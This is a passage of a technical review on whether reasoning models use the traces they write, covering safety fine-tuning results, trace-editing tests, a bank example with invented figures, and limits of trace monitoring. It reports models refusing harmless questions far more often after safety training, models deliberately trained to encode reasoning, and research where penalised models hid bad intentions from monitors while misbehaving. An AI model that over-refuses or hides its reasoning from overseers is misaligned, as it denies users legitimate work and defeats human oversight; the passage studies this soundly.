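Fine-tuning alone failed to teach the automatic mode. The Gemma model chose to reason on 21.9% of policies before training but only 0.4% afterwards, and the other model stopped reasoning completely. Only about one training case in seven was hard, so both models may have learned the more common option. Reinforcement learning raised the rates to 32% and 36%. Its reward compared each reasoned verdict with one the model gave without reasoning, and was highest when the reasoning corrected a mistake.

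### When fine-tuning does little or does harm

In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) tested three public sets of safety traces under similar conditions and found much less consistent gains. They also ran reinforcement learning on STAR-1's prompts without its traces. The table gives safety scores (1 is best) on AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions, and the percentage of AIME 2024 problems solved.

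| Training | AttaQ, R1-distilled 7B | AIME, R1-distilled 7B | AttaQ, Qwen3-8B | AIME, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 46.3 | 0.73 | 74.2 |
| R2D-R1 traces | 0.56 | 39.6 | 0.75 | 60.1 |
| SafeChain traces | 0.37 | 42.6 | 0.49 | 67.6 |
| STAR-1 traces | 0.76 | 46.9 | 0.78 | 74.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 49.5 | 0.81 | 75.2 |

SafeChain made Qwen3-8B much less safe and worse at mathematics. STAR-1 helped both models, but it raised the score of a third, IBM's Granite-4.0-Tiny, by only 0.02. Jia and colleagues attribute this to the source of the traces. DeepSeek-R1 wrote them, and the model that gained most was distilled from it. Granite also started from a higher score, so it had less room to improve.

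They conclude that fine-tuning isn't enough for reliable safety, but the results support only the narrower conclusion that a poor set of traces can be worse than none. Reinforcement learning beat STAR-1 by only 0.02 to 0.03 on AttaQ, though by 0.07 on a second safety test. None of the three sets uses a template as strict as R1-ALT's, so that template remains largely untested on model families other than R1 and s1.

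### Weighing the case or writing a verdict

A model that has learned to weigh a case should change its verdict when the relevant facts change, and keep it when only the wording changes. Some safety-trained models fail this test. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), models trained with STAR-1 and another method, SafePath, gave safe responses to every harmful request that was stated outright, but were less reliable when they had to piece the request together from fragments. Their refusals of harmless questions also rose, from 1.6% to 36.4% for one method and 41.2% for the other. The models seem to have learned to respond more to how a request looks than to what it would achieve.

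Even without special safety training, a model's decision to refuse or comply may be largely settled before it writes any reasoning. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, trained a simple classifier on the internal state of four reasoning models at the first token of the trace, and it predicted whether the model would eventually refuse with a ROC-AUC of 0.84 to 0.95. After the first fifth of a trace, different continuations rarely led to different decisions. About 74% of the apparent reversals in the traces came at points where at least 95% of sampled answers already gave the same decision.

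Ri and colleagues point out that an early decision isn't necessarily bad, because many requests are obviously harmful or obviously fine. But none of the four models improved on both harmful answers and over-refusal when reasoning was turned on. Existing safety training methods mostly made models refuse more without making their reasoning more likely to change the outcome.

Some results suggest that the written reasoning matters. Mou and colleagues gave safety traces to base models with no safety training, which had answered all the selected harmful requests. With the traces, the models gave harmful answers to only 1% to 6% of plain requests and 8% to 20% of jailbreaks. A trace can therefore steer an answer, but a trace that only announced a refusal might have had the same effect. The influence can also fade, since *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that the internal signal for refusing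 drops sharply at the tokens that close the reasoning.

Changing the rule is a more direct way to test whether a model weighs a request against the rule. This test can't be used on R1-ALT, because its template covers only whether a request is harmful and never mentions a policy. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) pairs each training prompt with a randomly chosen set of principles, so a fixed verdict for each kind of request would often be wrong. AdaGuard was tested on unfamiliar policies, and its high scores suggest that it uses the rule it is given. But it scored nearly as well with the reasoning fields empty, so it must do most of the comparison without written steps.

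The fields helped mainly on the hard policies, and not always there. Near the end of the Gemma model's training, reasoning corrected a wrong verdict on about 23% of the policies the model reasoned about and turned a correct one wrong on about 17%. Some of these changes would occur anyway if the model tried the same case twice. On the other 60%, reasoning didn't change whether the verdict was correct.

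## Testing whether the model uses the reasoning it writes

Kazemi Rad and colleagues could measure how much AdaGuard's reasoning fields mattered because they also ran the model without them. A developer can do something similar with any model trained on templated traces, by changing the trace and seeing what happens to the answer. A reasonable procedure has five tests:

1. Check that the model still writes a complete trace.
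2. Score the steps and the answer separately.
3. Change a slot so that a different answer should follow, and see whether it does.
4. Delete or reword steps.
5. Repeat the first four tests on cases that the template doesn't fit.

Suppose a bank trains a model on the four-step template for matching numbers in annual reports (locate, interpret, align, decide) and tests it on 200 new pairs of numbers. All figures for this model are invented.

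### Checking that the trace is still there

A model can stop writing traces while its accuracy goes up. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, fine-tuned four reasoning models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on chemistry questions. The training answers contained explanations but no separate traces. The researchers then sorted the models' responses into four kinds:

- **Complete:** the trace has content, and a program can separate it from the answer.
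- **Empty:** the tags for a trace are there, with nothing between them.
- **Missing:** the program can't find a trace.
- **Truncated:** the trace begins but never properly ends.

Twist and colleagues call the first kind "valid", but they check only its form and not whether the steps are correct.

By the end of training, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B wrote no complete traces on chemistry questions, although their accuracy on those questions had risen to between 50% and 57%. A developer tracking only accuracy would have thought the training was going well.

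The damage sometimes spread to other subjects. On the GSM8K word problems, Qwen3-8B wrote a complete trace in only 60% of its responses. Its accuracy was 80% overall but 98% when the trace was complete, which implies about 53% for the other responses. The model may have dropped the trace more often on harder problems, so this doesn't prove that losing the trace caused the errors.

The formatting of the chemistry examples had a large effect. These examples had no traces, so the researchers either left out the tags or inserted an empty pair. Llama-R1-8B kept none of its complete chemistry traces without the tags and 71% with the empty pair, while Qwen3-8B did better without tags. Excluding the empty pair from the training loss preserved many more traces in most of the models. Training on traces from GPT-5-mini worked very well for Llama-R1-8B, but Olmo-3-7B then wrote complete traces on only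 22% of the GSM8K problems.

Every example in a templated training set has a trace, so the main danger is probably a later round of training on answers alone. The check can also be stricter for a template, because a program can confirm that all four steps are present and in order, with every slot filled. Suppose all 200 of the bank's traces pass this check.

### Scoring steps and answers separately

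The bank next compares every slot with the reports and every answer with the known label.

| | Answer right | Answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace valid | 120 | 10 | 130 |
| Trace invalid | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

Accuracy is 170 out of 200, or 85%. This only justifies expecting about the same accuracy on similar pairs. Only 120 of the 170 right answers, or 71%, follow a valid trace, so the bank can't treat a right answer as a sign that the steps were right. The maze and word-problem studies found the same problem.

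The model is right in 92% of the cases with a valid trace (120 of 130) and 71% of those with an invalid one (50 of 70), so checking the trace gives some indication of whether to trust a new answer. But these figures don't show that the model used the steps it wrote, because an easy pair could lead to both a good trace and a good answer.

The ten wrong answers after valid traces are more direct evidence. The slots in this template determine the verdict, so each of those answers contradicted its trace. The 50 right answers after invalid traces are ambiguous. Some of the errors may be harmless, like a wrong date that still leads to "not equivalent", and in other cases the model may have ignored the trace and worked from the reports.

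### Changing a slot

To test whether the verdict depends on the slots, the bank picks 100 of the 200 traces at random and changes one fact in each. For the BHP pair, it changes the year of the first number from 2024 to 2023 wherever the trace repeats it. It then cuts off the last step and has the model write that step again, with the original reports still in the prompt. The verdict should now be "not equivalent". The verdict changes in 30 of the 100 traces.

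Allowing for sampling error, the true rate is probably between 22% and 40%. The bank can conclude that its model sometimes relies on the trace but usually keeps its verdict when the trace changes. It can't yet conclude that the other 70 traces had no effect, or that the content of the edit caused all 30 changes.

Editing a trace might change a model's answer even if the meaning stays the same, so the test needs a control. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) uses placebo edits, which alter the text but not its meaning. The bank could replace "FY2024" with "the 2024 financial year". If that changed 6 verdicts in 100, the content of the real edits would account for only about 24 of the 30 changes.

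The choice of traces matters too. It may seem natural to edit only traces that led to right answers, but this can raise the score. Suppose the 100 traces include 85 with right answers, and the verdict follows the edit in 28 of those and in 2 of the other 15. The rate is 30% overall but 33% among the right answers. Pan and Pan give the difference as

$$\Delta=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,C)}{P(C=1)}$$

where *A* is 1 if the answer follows the edit, *C* is 1 if the original answer was right, and Cov is their covariance. Here it is (0.28 − 0.30 × 0.85) / 0.85, or about 3 points. In their own arithmetic experiment, the rate for the model GLM-5.3 rose from 50.7% to 58.1% when they counted only the problems it had originally solved. They edited values in the problem, though, and not in the model's own trace, so their rate partly measures skill at solving a second, similar problem.

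*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) reports a test much closer to the bank's. The researchers asked 12 models to fill in a fixed structure and then give a decision that follows from it by a known rule. In one task, the model marks six to eight rubric items for a chemistry answer as true or false, and the weights of the true items add up to the grade. The researchers flipped items, asked for the grade again and compared it with the new total. The other structures were answers to sub-questions about a claim, a query for checking a statement against a table, and a record of a Python program's variables.

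The table gives the percentage of decisions that matched the structure, before and after the edit, for the two largest models.

| Task | Qwen3-235B, before | Qwen3-235B, after | Llama-3.1-70B, before | Llama-3.1-70B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | 83 | 83 | 70 | 77 |
| Fact checking | 45 | 12 | 81 | 74 |
| Statements about tables | 66 | 77 | 47 | 64 |
| Python programs | 74 | 17 | 60 | 47 |

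Qwen3-235B followed an edited rubric as reliably as its own but usually ignored an edited program record. Somov and colleagues attribute this difference to how easily a model can get the answer without using the written reasoning. A grade is hard to guess without adding up the rubric, whereas a strong model can work out a program's output from the code. The bank's model could similarly work from the reports directly, because they stay in the prompt.

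Ignoring the edit may not be a fault. An edit that gives a variable a false value misstates what the program does, so a model that still gives the program's true output has answered correctly.

Reasoning models sometimes notice such mistakes. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted the traces of nine models on 600 mathematical problems that all nine had solved. They altered the text in one of seven ways and let each model continue. Most models usually reached the right answer anyway. After the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying by 9, one model continued with "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the problem. Under the edit test, this would count as a failure to follow the trace, even though the model had clearly processed the false step.

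Error detection by the models probably doesn't fully explain the results in *Breaking the Chain*. Most of the models followed edits that introduced a mistake more often than edits that repaired one, and error detection should produce the opposite. However, the repairs were to cases the models had got wrong, which were probably harder.

Two further tests would help the bank interpret its 70 unchanged verdicts. First, it could let the model write freely after the edit and check whether the model corrects the year. A model trained on a strict template may never do so, because the template has no step for corrections. Second, the bank could remove the reports and leave only the edited trace. If the verdict then followed the edit in 95 cases out of 100, the model would be able to apply the last step but would normally rely on the reports. If the verdict followed the edit in about half the cases,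 the model probably couldn't apply the step.

Some models' decisions depend heavily on the trace. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn images into actions. When they replaced one model's trace with a wrong one but kept the images the same, its F1 for navigation decisions fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. Swapping a whole trace is a harsher test than changing one slot, especially if the wrong trace names the wrong action.

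### Deleting and rewording steps

Deleting part of a trace doesn't require knowing what the new answer should be, so this test works on almost any task. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted one sentence at a time from the traces of 16 models and asked each model for its answer again. Necessity is the percentage of deletions that changed the answer. The researchers also gave the model each sentence alone, and sufficiency is the percentage of sentences that produced the original answer. The table gives some of the results for film reviews, which the models labeled positive or negative, and for GSM8K.

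| Model | Reviews, necessity | Reviews, sufficiency | GSM8K, necessity | GSM8K, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 88.3 | 1.6 | 87.5 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8 | 44.3 | 91.3 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8 | 91.4 | 4.8 | 88.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 98.2 | 8.8 | 80.3 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5 | 79.5 | 1.4 | 90.9 |

There are good reasons to doubt Basu and Chakraborty's conclusions that most leading models write "decorative" reasoning and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks is what makes a model use its steps.

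The prompts for reviews contained the full review even in the test of single sentences, so GPT-5.4's sufficiency of 98.2% may only mean that it can tell whether a review is positive.

Deleting one step at a time can also miss reasoning the model uses, because a trace may make the same point twice. Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of the GSM8K problems when it had to answer directly and 96% when it wrote out steps, so the steps were useful, yet deleting any one of them rarely changed the answer. Two independent lines of reasoning are enough to cause this, because if either one leads to the answer, deleting a single sentence will never change it. The researchers reject redundancy as an explanation for GPT-5.4, arguing that a necessity of 0.1% would take at least 1,000 independent lines, but their own formula gives 1,000 as the maximum.

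The high scores are suspicious as well. Single sentences led o4-mini back to its original label only 1.6% of the time, while random guessing between two labels would do so about half the time. This seems more likely to result from the scoring program counting blank or unreadable replies as changed answers than from careful reasoning. A similar fault occurred elsewhere in the study, where correcting the program that extracted answers cut Claude's necessity score on a news-sorting task from 73% to 3.5%.

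The evidence about training is also weak. The DeepSeek models in the "RL-trained" group are distilled, so they learned by fine-tuning. And the researchers classified Grok-4's reasoning mode as lacking RL training partly because of how it behaved in the tests, which makes the argument circular.

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, by Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), tested 14 models on multiple-choice medical questions using 30 kinds of edit, 17 to the trace and 13 to the question. One edit changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. Llama-3.1-8B kept writing about acute mountain sickness and chose the same drug.

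Among the 11 models with readable traces, 72.9% of the clinically meaningful edits to questions changed neither the answer nor the relevant part of the trace. Only 10.5% of the new traces mentioned the new detail. Editing the trace also had little effect on accuracy, which changed by no more than 1.6 points in 11 of the 14 models. In nine models that also answered without a trace, the median difference in accuracy was 0.4 points in favour of answering directly.

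Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and judged that the original answer remained defensible in 98.5% of them. Keeping the original answer was therefore usually fine, and the 72.9% mostly reflects traces that didn't mention the edit. That figure doesn't separate traces that left out a detail with no bearing on the question, which can be reasonable, from traces that misread the question, such as by writing "acute" where the question has "chronic".

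The accuracy results are stronger evidence, since they don't depend on what the trace mentions. But the models still had the question when they continued from a damaged trace, and average accuracy can stay the same even if some right answers became wrong and some wrong ones became right. Xu and colleagues use "decorative" to mean only that the trace doesn't drive the choice of answer. They note that such a trace may still describe the case correctly and help a reader check it.

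Replacing a step and letting the model rewrite everything after it is less disruptive than deleting the step. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) used replacement and found many dispensable steps, though on only ten questions.

Rewording a trace tests whether the model's answer depends on the phrasing. It shouldn't, but in experiments by von Recum and colleagues, rewording lowered accuracy more consistently than inserting errors did. The reworded traces contained fewer expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in about 7% of sentences instead of 15%. A drop in accuracy after rewording therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the original wording contained a hidden code. The result also raises concern about templates, which usually leave out doubt.

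For the bank's template, deleting a step is less informative than changing a slot. The year appears in three of the four steps, so deleting one step still leaves the year in others. Deleting a step also gives the model a kind of trace it never saw in training.

### Trying the tests on models with known faults

A developer can't look up whether a trace is faithful, so it is hard to know whether any of these tests works. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, dealt with this by building the faults in. They fine-tuned copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think on 5,000 examples for each of three tasks, such as counting business days between two dates. Each faulty version had its own kind of training data:

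- **Reasoning after the fact:** the prompt already contained the answer, and the model learned to write a trace for it.
- **Encoded reasoning:** the trace replaced numbers and key terms with substitutes from a codebook.
- **Internalised reasoning:** the trace came from an unrelated task, as in the swapped-maze experiments, but the answer was right.

The researchers then measured how the probability of the model's answer changed when they removed the trace, reworded it or replaced it with an irrelevant one. The score for removal is

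$$\frac{\log p_1-\log p_0}{-(\log p_1+\log p_0)}$$

where *p*₁ is the probability of the answer with the trace and *p*₀ the probability without it. A score near 1 means that the trace was needed, and a score near 0 means that it made no difference.

Removal detected after-the-fact reasoning, rewording detected the code, and replacement detected internalised reasoning. The differences from the original model generally grew during training, but the signal from rewording was clearest early on and tended to fade, so a single check at the end could miss it.

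These were easy cases, however. The model that reasoned after the fact still had the answer in its prompt during the removal test, so it could copy it. The replacement test gave the internalised model the same kind of irrelevant text it had learned to write. The study therefore shows that each measure can detect an extreme fault that closely matches it. A model like the bank's, which uses its trace for some cases and not for others, would be much harder to diagnose.

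The removal score can also mislead. It is 0.99 if removing the trace lowers the answer's probability from 99% to 10%, but it is still 0.83 if the probability falls only to 90%. A developer should therefore look at the probabilities themselves.

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues warn that a model trained heavily on one format may score too high on these tests, because removing or replacing the trace puts it in an unfamiliar situation. The bank's model has always given its verdict after four steps, so it might do badly without them even if it never used their content. Changing a slot avoids most of this problem because the edited trace still follows the template.

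### Repeating the tests outside the template

A good result on ordinary cases is weak evidence of how a model will do on unusual ones. Qwen3-235B followed edited rubrics but not edited program records. Nemotron-7B lost every complete trace on chemistry questions but kept nearly all of them on GSM8K.

The bank could add 50 pairs in which one paragraph gives no date, so the right verdict is "cannot tell". Suppose the model writes a complete trace for all 50 but reaches the right verdict in only 9. It would pass the first test and fail the second, probably because it filled the date slot with a guess. Other useful additions are share tables that the company has withdrawn, companies that changed their financial year, and prompts that rename the two verdicts.

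The bank's slot edits need variety too. A careful model should reject an inserted date that appears nowhere in the report, but its verdict should follow an edit that corrects a date it got wrong. A single rate for "following the trace" would mix desirable and undesirable behaviour, so the rates for the two kinds of edit should be reported separately.

### What this means for people and systems that read traces

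Many organisations plan to supervise models by having human reviewers or a second model check their traces for warning signs. A template weakens this supervision because it fixes much of the text in advance. If every trace that ends in "equivalent" states that the company and the date match, that statement is equally likely whether the model compared them carefully or not at all, so it is no evidence that the model made the comparison.

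The bank's 70 invalid traces are as fluent as its 130 valid ones. A reviewer can tell them apart only by comparing the slots with the reports, and the readers who rated templated traces the clearest might feel little need to make that comparison.

A template can hide a model's shortcuts from a monitoring system. Suppose a model that sorts bank transactions learns to guess the purpose from the time of day. The template has slots for the account holder, the memo and the other party, so the trace will still list those and then give the guess. A free-form trace might also omit the shortcut, but the format would at least allow the model to mention it. If a templated trace contains nothing suspicious, that is very weak evidence that the model is doing what the trace describes.

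Liu, Williams-King and colleagues describe OpenAI research in which penalising bad intentions in the written reasoning led models to hide those intentions while continuing to misbehave. The research tested a penalty rather than templates, so it isn't evidence that templated fine-tuning has the same effect.

Making the answer depend more on the trace would help reviewers, but it would also let anyone who can alter the trace alter the answer, as the collapse in navigation decisions shows. Basu and Chakraborty also found that models with higher scores for using their steps tended to give in more often when someone insisted on a wrong answer. That correlation is based on 11 models and isn't statistically significant, and the problems with their scores affect it too.

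When a fixed rule connects the slots to the verdict, a developer can use a program instead of the model to apply it. Somov and colleagues had models pass their filled-in structures to a program that computed the decision, which removed most of the inconsistency. Stronger instructions helped only a little. In the bank's case, a program could return "not equivalent" whenever the two date slots differ. Reviewers would then know exactly how the verdict follows from the slots, but they would still have to check the dates against the reports.
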